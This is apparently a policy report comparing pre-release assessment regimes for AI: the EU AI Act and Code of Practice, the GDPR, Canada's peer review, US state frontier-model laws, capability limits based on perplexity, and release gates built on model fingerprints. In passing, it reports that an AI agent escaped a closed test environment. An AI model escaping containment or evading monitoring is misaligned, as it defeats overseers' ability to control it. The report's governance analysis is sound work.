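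The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies in the other areas of Annex III without new legislation. It must take into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could delay any change for a long time, because few firms will invest in becoming assessors of recruitment or benefits software while the law does not require their assessments.

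### The AI Office as assessor

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a new role in pre-market assessment through Article 75(1e). Two conditions make that role narrow, although the wording sounds broad.

The system must first be one that the AI Office supervises. The Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed the model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category excludes AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

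The system must also be high-risk and need an outside assessment under Article 43. If the developer of a general-purpose model uses it to build a recruitment tool, the AI Office supervises the tool, but Article 75(1e) does not apply because providers assess their own recruitment systems. If the same developer builds a tool that infers callers' emotions from their voices, the tool is biometric, and Article 75(1e) applies unless self-assessment is allowed and the developer chooses it. The new check therefore covers little besides biometrics for systems built on a company's own model.

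Notified bodies will carry out the assessments for the Commission, which can immediately remove one that performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. This could be more independent than the usual arrangement, because the Commission apparently chooses the assessor. A notified body that wants more work would then have to satisfy the Commission instead of the company whose product it examines. The arrangement would be a sensible model for other high-risk systems if the EU ever extends outside assessment to them.

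### Notifying a FRIA and consulting on a DPIA

Unlike these checks, the FRIA examines how the housing office will use the model. But Article 27(3), as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, does not require the authority that receives the results to read them or respond. If a system was released through the emergency route, deployers may be exempt from notifying the authority of the results.

The GDPR gives the regulator a larger role. Under Article 36, an organisation whose DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. If the authority thinks the processing would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in complex cases. It can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

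Suppose the housing office finishes both documents on 1 March and its DPIA concludes that the unequal burden on the minority group is still a high risk. The FRIA rules would let the office send the template and switch the model on the next day, but the GDPR would require it to consult the authority and wait until 26 April, or 7 June if the authority took the full extension. If the authority didn't reply, its silence would not count as approval under the GDPR. The office could probably begin at its own risk, but the authority could still intervene later.

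Article 36 of the GDPR requires an organisation to consult the regulator only if the organisation itself rates the remaining risk as high. This is a weakness, because an organisation that complacently rates the risk as medium can start at once, while one that honestly reports a high risk may wait up to 14 weeks. A regulator could reduce the incentive to underrate risk by examining a random sample of the data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) that reported no high risk.

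Article 36 also lets countries require organisations to obtain prior authorisation for processing they carry out in the public interest, such as processing for social protection. A country could therefore require prior approval for benefit-fraud models that use personal data without waiting for a change to the AI Act.

### Canada's peer review

The Government of Canada requires at least one qualified outside expert to review an automated decision system before launch if it is at impact level II or III. Level IV systems need at least two experts, who write separate reports. The government still decides whether to use the system. Reviewers normally need five years' relevant experience and can come from universities, civil society, other public bodies or private firms.

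The reviewer first checks the answers in the AIA against the evidence to confirm the impact level. If errors in the answers require an update, the review should pause until the department has dealt with them. The reviewer then examines matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and security, with access to the model where possible. The final report identifies the model version and separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch.

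The report and the department's response then go to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. The government encourages the department to publish its response alongside the review.

Higher impact levels have also required more senior approval. In the directive's original schedule, levels I and II needed no special approval, level III needed approval from the department's most senior official, and level IV needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Somebody outside the department could therefore refuse only at level IV. Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft, added a requirement to approve the assessment itself, changing the duty to complete and release the AIA into one to complete, approve and publish it. The government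 amended the directive in June 2025, after its fourth review, according to Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Level I systems do not need peer review. The employment insurance model scored just inside level I, so no outside expert had to check the department's contradictory and debatable answers. If an AIA wrongly puts a system in level I, the system also skips the check most likely to find the mistake. A short outside check of every AIA that scores just below a level boundary would fix most of this problem.

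The department also chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. The Government of Canada treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that reviewers must disclose, and recommends experts from outside the department. It also warns against departments reviewing each other's systems. These precautions are sensible, but a consultant who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. The requirement to publish probably does more to keep reviewers honest, because other experts can read what they wrote.

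### Softer designs in South Korea and Australia

South Korea uses government purchasing to encourage impact assessments. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, asks businesses that offer high-impact AI to try to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand. State bodies that want to use such a product must give priority consideration to those that have been assessed.

If a Korean housing office received two similar bids, one with an assessment and one without, it should favour the first. It could still choose the other if that was clearly better or had no rival. As worded, the preference depends on whether an assessment took place rather than on what it found, so a careless assessment could earn a vendor the same advantage as a thorough one. The rule also has no effect on companies that do not sell to the state, but it delays nobody and still gives vendors a commercial reason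 to carry out assessments.

Australia relies on administrative policy. The second version of its policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in December 2025, and agencies are phasing in its new duties. Each use of AI within its scope must have an accountable owner and an impact assessment, and uses that the agency rates as high-risk get more senior internal oversight. Like M-25-21, the policy leaves the decision to the agency. The main protection is that a named person is answerable for the system, which helps only if someone later questions that person about it.

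### Independence and delay

The case for outside approval is strongest when insiders have the most to gain from a favourable answer. The housing vendor wants to make a sale, and the head of the benefits service wants to recover money lost to fraud. Either could see an overall wrongful-flag rate of 3.6% and look no further, which an outsider has less reason to do.

The first argument against requiring approval before use is that waiting can do harm. Canada suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review. If the housing office spent three months on one and checked claims at random in the meantime, it would find 15 frauds instead of 150. It would also investigate about 485 honest claims instead of 350, so the delay would burden honest people as well as cost public money.

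Whether the review is worth the delay depends on what it finds and whether the office acts on it. If the reviewer noticed the disparity and the office switched to the version without the shared-address input, the office would investigate 260 fewer honest claims a year. This would make up for the 135 extra investigations in about six months, but the office would not recover the missed frauds. If the reviewer found nothing, or the office ignored the advice, the delay's only benefits would be reassurance and fewer investigations of the minority group, whose members would have had about 97 honest claims investigated during those three months instead of 140.

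Supporters of faster approval also point to regulators' limited capacity. Vought tells agencies to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks, and a regulator with ten staff and a thousand applications would be one. Limited capacity also affects internal approval. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller agencies, including those whose tools matter most to people on low incomes, may struggle to build the same safeguards as well-funded ones. An outside assessor that serves many agencies could help them, because they would not each have to hire their own experts.

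Lack of time is a weaker excuse than it sounds. Anex-Ries pointed out in FedScoop's April survey that M-25-21 kept many of the practices from the previous administration's policy, so agencies had been working on them since March 2024. Much of the delay that agencies blame on approval requirements comes from starting the work late. They could avoid a good part of it by following Canada's advice to begin the review early enough to fix any problems found.

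The rule for when a regulator does not respond to an application matters as much as the choice of assessor. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed regulator will let through systems it has not reviewed, but if it counts as refusal, those systems will be blocked and political pressure to abolish the approval requirement will soon follow. Approval by silence is reasonable for a six-month trial that the provider can end at any time, but it would be a poor rule for a system that can cause a family to lose its flat.

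For most systems, the best compromise is probably to have an outsider check the evidence by a fixed date and leave the decision to a named official, who must publish reasons if they reject the outsider's advice. Canada comes closest to this. Giving the outsider a veto is easier to justify where the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, or where the organisation has previously misclassified its own system as low-risk. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a proposal without legal force, provides for an expert audit, an expert board and a supervisory authority. A legislature wanting stronger outside review of public bodies could start from that text.

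## Safety reports for general-purpose models before release

The housing office can count how many honest claims its fraud model flags because the model does one job. The supplier of the language model inside the vendor's product can't make a similar count, because its customers might use the model to summarise claimants' letters, write software, tutor children or plan a chemistry experiment, and many uses don't exist yet when the supplier releases it. An assessment that tried to cover every use would either never be finished or contain only generalities.

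Regulators therefore ask developers of such models about capabilities instead of uses. The developer reports what the model can do, whether someone could use it to cause a catastrophe, and what prevents that. Such a report can't replace an impact assessment, because it might correctly show that a language model gives no useful help to someone building a weapon and still contain nothing about how the model reads letters from people writing in their second language.

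### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet these duties.

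Signing the Code is voluntary, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the chapter's drafting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it must still comply with the Act.

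A signatory starts by identifying the systemic risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each could arise. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and severe each harm is.

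The provider must also set acceptance criteria. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin. Suppose a provider runs 40 simulated cyberattacks and sets the start of a dangerous tier at 20 successes, with a margin of four. A model that succeeds 17 times is below the tier but inside the margin, so the provider would have to treat it as dangerous and apply the safeguards planned for that tier. The margin allows for the possibility that testers may not have found everything the model can do and that users may find better methods after release.

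Under the chapter, a provider may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict it, withhold it or take it off the market. This condition is broader than most because it also covers the provider's own use of the model. But the provider chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable, much as the housing vendor does under Article 9.

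### What the model report contains and when it is due

The provider records all this in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report has five main parts:

- a description of the model, how the provider trained it, and how it should behave;
- the reasons for proceeding, including the safety margins, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and any part that outsiders played in the decision;
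- the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, with random samples of what the model produced in the tests;
- reports from independent evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none;
- any important changes that the model makes to the wider risks from AI.

The second part is the most useful to a regulator. If a provider writes, "our reasons would no longer hold if the model could complete 16 of the 40 attacks," the AI Office can repeat the test.

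The AI Office should have the full report by the time the provider places the model on the market. The provider may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and already has an interim report with the reasons for proceeding. The AI Office could therefore have the provider's conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks after launch.

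A provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. These rules are firmer than those for the FRIA, but they cover only systemic risk, so the unannounced update that made the housing product less fair would probably not trigger them.

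The AI Office does not approve the report, and the provider can release the model without waiting for a response. The Office tests certain high-risk systems before they reach the market, but not the models themselves. It does get some warning, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The wording does not clearly exclude a restriction before launch, but the Commission would need to learn of the danger in time, and the report describing it may arrive on launch day. In practice, the AI Office will mostly act after launch. It has been able to enforce the rules on new models only since August 2026, and must wait until August 2027 for models that predate the rules, according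 to the timetable in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

### California and New York

California's SB 53 also requires a report, but one addressed to the public. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

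The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the forms of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns risk, and only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may publish the report as a section of the system card, the technical document that many of them release with a model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

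The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also affects release by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold without particular safeguards, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore relax a threshold, release the model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. In the statute's findings, the legislature stated that it wanted more transparency and expected safety to depend partly on developers taking due care.

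In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops that ban and follows California's design. It has the same timing for the transparency report and the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

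New York adds a dedicated regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use that power to specify what a risk summary must contain, which California's statute leaves largely to the developer.

| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
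|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Act's duties since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main reader | AI Office | Public | Public |
| Due | By release; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By release | By release |
| Content on risk | Full assessment and reasons for proceeding | Summaries, from large developers | Summaries, from large developers |
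| New report or update | Case for acceptance undermined; every six months for top models | Substantial modification | Substantial modification |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |

### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

None of these laws sets a level of capability that a developer may not exceed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on such levels among themselves. The limits would cap how far AI may exceed human ability, and could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI would let a lab pass the first limit only while humans could still monitor a model's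 behaviour.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training (pretraining) and before later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model reads a text of N tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each actual next token a probability p:

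- loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N
- perplexity = e^loss

A model has a perplexity of 2 if it gives every correct token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives each a probability of one quarter. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be the lowest perplexity a lab's model may have.

A limit based on pretraining loss is harder to dispute than a developer's opinion that its risks are acceptable. It can also give early warning, because a lab knows the loss before training ends, but that warning can be short. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the model-testing organisation METR, found that loss on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a lab would have taken more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below the current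 level. At the new rate, it would take under four months, leaving only that time to agree on safeguards and check them.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. There is good evidence for the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. Their losses were roughly the same, so a limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

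A limit on pre-training perplexity would be easier to game than an ordinary benchmark, because labs would want a bad score, and a bad score is easy to produce. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing development, and could be part of a better scheme.

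Even honest labs might report figures that can't be compared. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 0.40 and 0.50. If the minimum allowed loss were 0.45 per token, only the first model would be in breach. Dividing by the number of characters instead would make the figures comparable, provided that every lab used the same text.

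### Who would check

Constantin notes that the essay does not say who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. At present nobody outside OpenAI could check compliance, because the company measures loss on its own private code. A checker would need a secret set of test files, access to each lab's model as it was after pretraining, and some assurance that the lab went on to develop that same model. An independent evaluator could measure the loss if the labs gave it access. In the EU, the AI Office can already demand access to a model to evaluate it, and could probably add a loss test to its other tests.

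Measuring the safeguards would be harder, because there is no agreed threshold yet for whether people can monitor a model. The proposal therefore has a fairly precise trigger but a vague condition for going further, which labs in a hurry would dispute. The acceptance criteria in the EU Code would be a reasonable starting point, because under them providers must at least state in advance which results would stop them.

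The United States has no federal body that could control the release of AI models. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders couldn't tell what the tests covered.

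### Whether the law should allow a regulator to withhold release

A power to block release is easiest to defend when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a recall order can't get those copies back. A developer that keeps the weights private can switch the model off, but that doesn't undo a cyberattack someone has already carried out with it. The EU's powers after release are therefore weakest against the harms it requires the report to address.

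Competition strengthens the case for a binding rule. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. A company that falls behind because it paused alone has a reason to make its next pause shorter. A rule that binds every developer removes that reason, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants one. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also wants the US government to be able to halt advanced AI development temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

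Opponents can reply that a regulator would have no agreed standard for refusing a release. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft because engineers broadly agree on what makes one safe, but AI developers still choose their own tiers. Without a standard, an official with a veto could refuse a model because its answers embarrass the government, or approve one because its maker has friends there. China's filing system shows that a state can use the same review to screen for dangerous capabilities and for political content. Delay also harms people, since a model that helps an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it first. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

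Release may also be too late to require a safety report. A developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before anyone else sees it, and a strict rule on release would give the developer a reason to do so for longer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

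The objection about standards seems the most serious, but it applies more to an open-ended veto than to a narrow power to delay. A law could let a regulator hold a release for 30 days, with appeal to a court, if the report is missing or if the developer's results fall inside its own safety margin. In the example of the 40 simulated attacks, the regulator would have to check that 17 is more than 16 and that the provider had put in place the safeguards it promised for that result. It would not have to decide how much danger is tolerable. This would tempt developers to set generous tiers, so the regulator would also need to see the tiers and be able to object to them before testing began.

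## Release software that refuses unassessed systems

A regulator can order a company to delay a release, but the order works only if the company's staff obey it. An organisation can make its own rule harder to break by setting up its release software to block any AI system without a current assessment. Software companies already use most of the necessary tools to keep faulty or tampered code out of their products.

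### The four parts

A model registry is a catalogue of the models an organisation may run. For each version, it holds the files, a record of how they were produced, and notes such as test results. The documentation of MLflow, an open-source registry, suggests labelling a version "pending" while staff check it and "approved" afterwards. The label is only text, so it is unreliable unless the organisation restricts who can write it.

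A release pipeline is a program that moves new software from developers' machines to the machines in daily use. It runs tests and stops if one fails. Organisations can also write their policies as code for the pipeline to apply. In *Policy Cards* (2025), for example, each AI agent comes with a machine-readable file of rules, and the pipeline rejects the agent if that file is invalid.

An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the usual format, which consists of a subject, a type of assertion, the assertion itself and a signature. The housing office's attestation might have the model's files as its subject, "impact assessment" as its type, and an assertion that the office has assessed those files for use in choosing which claims to check. SLSA, a software security framework, has a related format in which a trusted party checks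 the software against a policy and signs a summary of the result. A vendor that won't show customers its training records might agree to this, though the customers would then depend on the checker's judgement.

A run-time access check happens whenever the system starts or someone requests a result. It is necessary because the pipeline acts only at release and would miss a record that expired a month later.

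### What the fingerprint has to cover

The gate has to identify the exact version that someone assessed, and a name is not enough. MLflow lets staff attach a name such as "champion" to one version and later move it to another, after which every program that loads "champion" gets the new model. A version fingerprint is a short string that a computer calculates from the contents of the files, and it changes if anyone changes a single character.

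Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard under which a publisher lists the fingerprint of every file in a model and signs the list. The signature shows who published the model and that nobody has altered it since, but it is no evidence that the model is fair. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating attestations as automatic proof that a system is safe, that it meets a requirement or that someone with authority approved it.

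The list should include everything that affects the results, such as the housing model's cut-off score. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, studied a chatbot that looked up its answers in 84,000 documents. Its owners rebuilt the document store three times in six weeks, and the share of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model had not changed, so a fingerprint of the model alone would have matched throughout.

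Many people also run a compressed copy of a model instead of the original that its developer signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on the sharing site Hugging Face. None included enough information for an outsider to recreate the compressed file exactly, so outsiders cannot use the developer's signature to verify the copy. An organisation should therefore test and fingerprint the copy it will run. That ties the assessment to the right file, although whoever compressed the model could still have hidden something that the tests miss.

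Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, can verify a program's signature before starting it. But the program often downloads its model afterwards, so this check doesn't cover the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes calculating the model's fingerprint during the download. For a 140-gigabyte model, this added less than 0.1% to the download time, while a separate check afterwards added 53%.

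### The check, step by step

The gate has seven inputs. The system's identity, version fingerprint and intended use describe the request. The assessment record and its approver, expiry date and conditions come from the registry.

1. Calculate the fingerprint of the files that are about to run.
2. Find an assessment record for the same system, fingerprint and use. If there is none, go to step 6.
3. Check that the signature on the record is genuine and belongs to someone who may approve this kind of system. If not, go to step 6.
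4. Compare today's date with the expiry date. If the record has expired, go to step 6.
5. Test the conditions. If one fails, go to step 6. If all hold, answer "allow with conditions" and keep testing them. If the record has no conditions, answer "allow".
6. Look for a signed waiver for the same system, fingerprint and use. If its end date has not passed, answer "time-limited waiver" and alert the official responsible. Otherwise answer "refuse".

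Step 2 requires an exact match because checking only for the vendor's signature is too weak. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker could substitute an older version that the vendor also signed. The housing vendor's original model, which wrongly flagged the minority group at 2.7 times the rate for everyone else, would pass that check.

If the gate can't complete a step, perhaps because the registry is offline, it should refuse the system. Otherwise an attacker could get past it by deleting the signature. But a fault in the registry can then stop a system that people need. The housing office could check claims at random for a day, but a hospital might want a second copy of its registry.

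### Three cases at the housing office

Suppose the office approves the version without the shared-address input, for which that ratio is 1.4. The head of the benefits service signs the record on 1 February 2027, and it expires a year later. Under its two conditions, the office must keep paying claimants during checks, and the ratio must stay below 1.5 in a weekly test on old claims. The table shortens the fingerprints to four characters.

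| | Valid record | New version, old record | Same version, new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the files | 7c1e | b402 | 7c1e |
| Fingerprint in the record | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Use requested | Choosing claims to check | Choosing claims to check | Choosing tenants to evict |
| Use in the record | Choosing claims to check | Choosing claims to check | Choosing claims to check |
| Answer | Allow with conditions | Refuse | Refuse |

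In June the office starts the model as usual, and everything matches. In July the vendor sends an update, and a staff member moves the "approved" label to it. The gate ignores the label and refuses the update because no record has its fingerprint. The office can keep running the old version in the meantime.

Requiring an exact match also blocks harmless updates, such as a corrected spelling on a screen. The office can reduce this burden by approving a set of tests in advance, as the vendor can for its yearly retraining. The pipeline could then automatically issue a new record for any version that passes, as long as the update changes nothing else in the assessment. If an update closes an urgent security hole, an official could sign a 14-day waiver while the tests run.

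In September the city's housing managers request the scores to choose which tenants to evict. The model hasn't changed, so a gate that checked only its version would release the scores. This gate refuses only because the request states the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a typical access policy describes the user, the device and the data but has no field for the action. The office has to add that field and give each approved use its own access key. Even then, an investigator could email the managers a spreadsheet of scores, and no check on the model would prevent it.

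### What a machine can verify

| A machine can verify | A person has to judge |
|---|---|
| A record exists for this version and use | Whether the record describes the use honestly |
| The signature is genuine | Whether the approver understood the assessment |
| The expiry date has not passed | Whether circumstances have changed since the approver signed |
| The test score is within the limit | Whether the limit is right and the test covers the right groups |
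| The section on harms has been completed | Whether the harms listed are the right ones |

Paul and Nandy tried to automate as much as they could. They turned the AI Act's technical requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks. Where the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, the provider has to declare a number:

- required pass rate = the higher of (an outside minimum) and (the rate the provider claims − the drop it allows)

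If a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, allows a drop of 3 points and faces an outside minimum of 90%, the required rate is 92%. A provider that claims 91% has to reach only 90%, so the formula gives providers a reason to claim less. The formula's advantage is that an auditor can see and dispute each number.

On the chatbot, these checks found the same eight problems as a manual audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had found, so most of the remaining work was judgement. The trial covered only two systems, and the checks rely on someone having already classified each system correctly. Paul and Nandy say the main risk is misplaced confidence, because a system can pass and still have problems the checks don't test for. A check on overall accuracy, for example, would miss the disparity in the housing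 model.

### An older gate: the authorisation to operate

US federal agencies already require named officials to approve ordinary information systems before use. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a senior official reads a package of security and privacy plans, assessment reports and planned repairs. The official then accepts the risk and issues an authorisation to operate, or refuses to authorise the system. An authorisation comes with conditions and normally an end date. If the official refuses to authorise a system that is already running, all activity stops.

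Two of its rules would improve an AI gate. A new official must review the package and personally accept the risk, so no system keeps running on the approval of someone who has left. An agency may also rely on another agency's package for a shared system, but its own official must still sign an "authorization to use". One city could likewise reuse another's assessment of the housing model, but its own official would have to accept the risk to its claimants.

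The authorisation differs from the gate above mainly in that it contains no fingerprint and people have to enforce it. An upgraded application or a new mission can trigger a review only if someone judges the change significant. NIST encourages automated monitoring but warns that the tools may not produce enough information for the official's decision, in which case people must assess the rest by hand.

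Agencies have often run systems without authorisation. In 2023, only 44% of the State Department's 494 information systems were authorised, according to a Federal News Network interview about *Cybersecurity* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO told the department to obtain valid authorisations for its systems, and the recommendation was still open in June 2026. Security Magazine reported that a Senate subcommittee found the Department of Homeland Security had run systems without valid authorisations for seven consecutive fiscal years.

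Software that enforced the rule would have prevented this, but switching it on in 2023 could have stopped more than half of the State Department's systems at once. An organisation with a backlog should therefore start with a gate that only issues warnings, and set a date for it to begin refusing unassessed systems. Kliukovkin recommends a warning period for existing systems but stresses that warnings alone provide no protection.

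### How the gate fails

The easiest way to avoid the release software's check is to buy a tool that doesn't go through it. GAO found that the State Department's bureaus bought much of their own equipment and ran many of their own systems. A manager at the housing office could pay for an online scoring service with a city credit card. The best countermeasure is a second check on something every tool needs. The finance department could reject invoices for AI tools that have no registry number, and the claims database could refuse connections from unregistered programs. Staff could still paste claims into a public chatbot, so the office would also have to block such sites or log visits to them.

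People can also change an approved system without going through the pipeline. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs, found changes to mission-critical systems that had not followed the standard procedure. The department also lacked a fully working automated process for detecting unauthorised changes and removing prohibited software. It rejected the auditors' recommendations, saying its existing controls already served the purpose. Repeating the fingerprint check every night would catch most such changes within a day.

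A supplier's remote updates are harder to catch, because the office can't fingerprint the files of a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The contract can require the supplier to sign a statement of which model version produced each answer, and the gate can refuse answers without one. Since the supplier might state the wrong version, the office still needs its weekly test, with software that suspends the product if the ratio reaches 1.5. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research, describes a system called GovernAI that can quarantine or withdraw a model after it fails a fairness threshold. Somebody also has to read what suppliers send. In a later audit of cloud services, GAO had to tell the State Department to review the monitoring reports for one of its systems.

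A 14-day waiver becomes permanent if an official keeps renewing it. M-25-21 relies on officials to recertify waivers each year, but software can enforce an end date and limit renewals. For example, it could allow only one renewal, signed by someone more senior. *Supply Chain Verification*, the documentation for DevGuard, a software security tool, advises that any emergency bypass trigger a high-priority alert. The office also needs a workable way to choose claims without the model, or officials will be afraid to let the waiver lapse.

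Finally, staff may fill in the form just to pass. If the gate requires 200 words on harms, they will write 200 words whether or not they have thought about the harms. The office can limit this by copying test results automatically from the pipeline and by having an outsider compare a random sample of records with the case files. If the outsider checks one record in ten, someone who writes five careless records has a 41% chance of having at least one checked. The outsider should be able to revoke a bad record, after which the gate would refuse the system.

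Independently reviewing every system takes more reviewers than organisations tend to employ. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the independent assessment group could examine only a small portion of the systems that came up for authorisation in a year, according to the department's Office of Inspector General. Choosing some of those systems at random would at least keep the owners of the others from knowing in advance that theirs would not be examined.

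## Penalties, withdrawal orders and the record of compliance

Release software stops an unassessed model only in organisations that have installed it. Elsewhere, the model runs until someone with the legal power to do so orders it shut down, or until its owner withdraws it because a fine seems too likely. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities will hold most of these powers, which vary depending on which document is missing.

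### What a European regulator can order

Article 83 of the AI Act requires authorities to act on missing formalities, even without proof that a model harmed anyone. If the housing vendor has not signed a declaration of conformity, affixed the CE mark, registered its product or made the technical documentation available, the authority must tell it to fix the omission. If the vendor still does nothing, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

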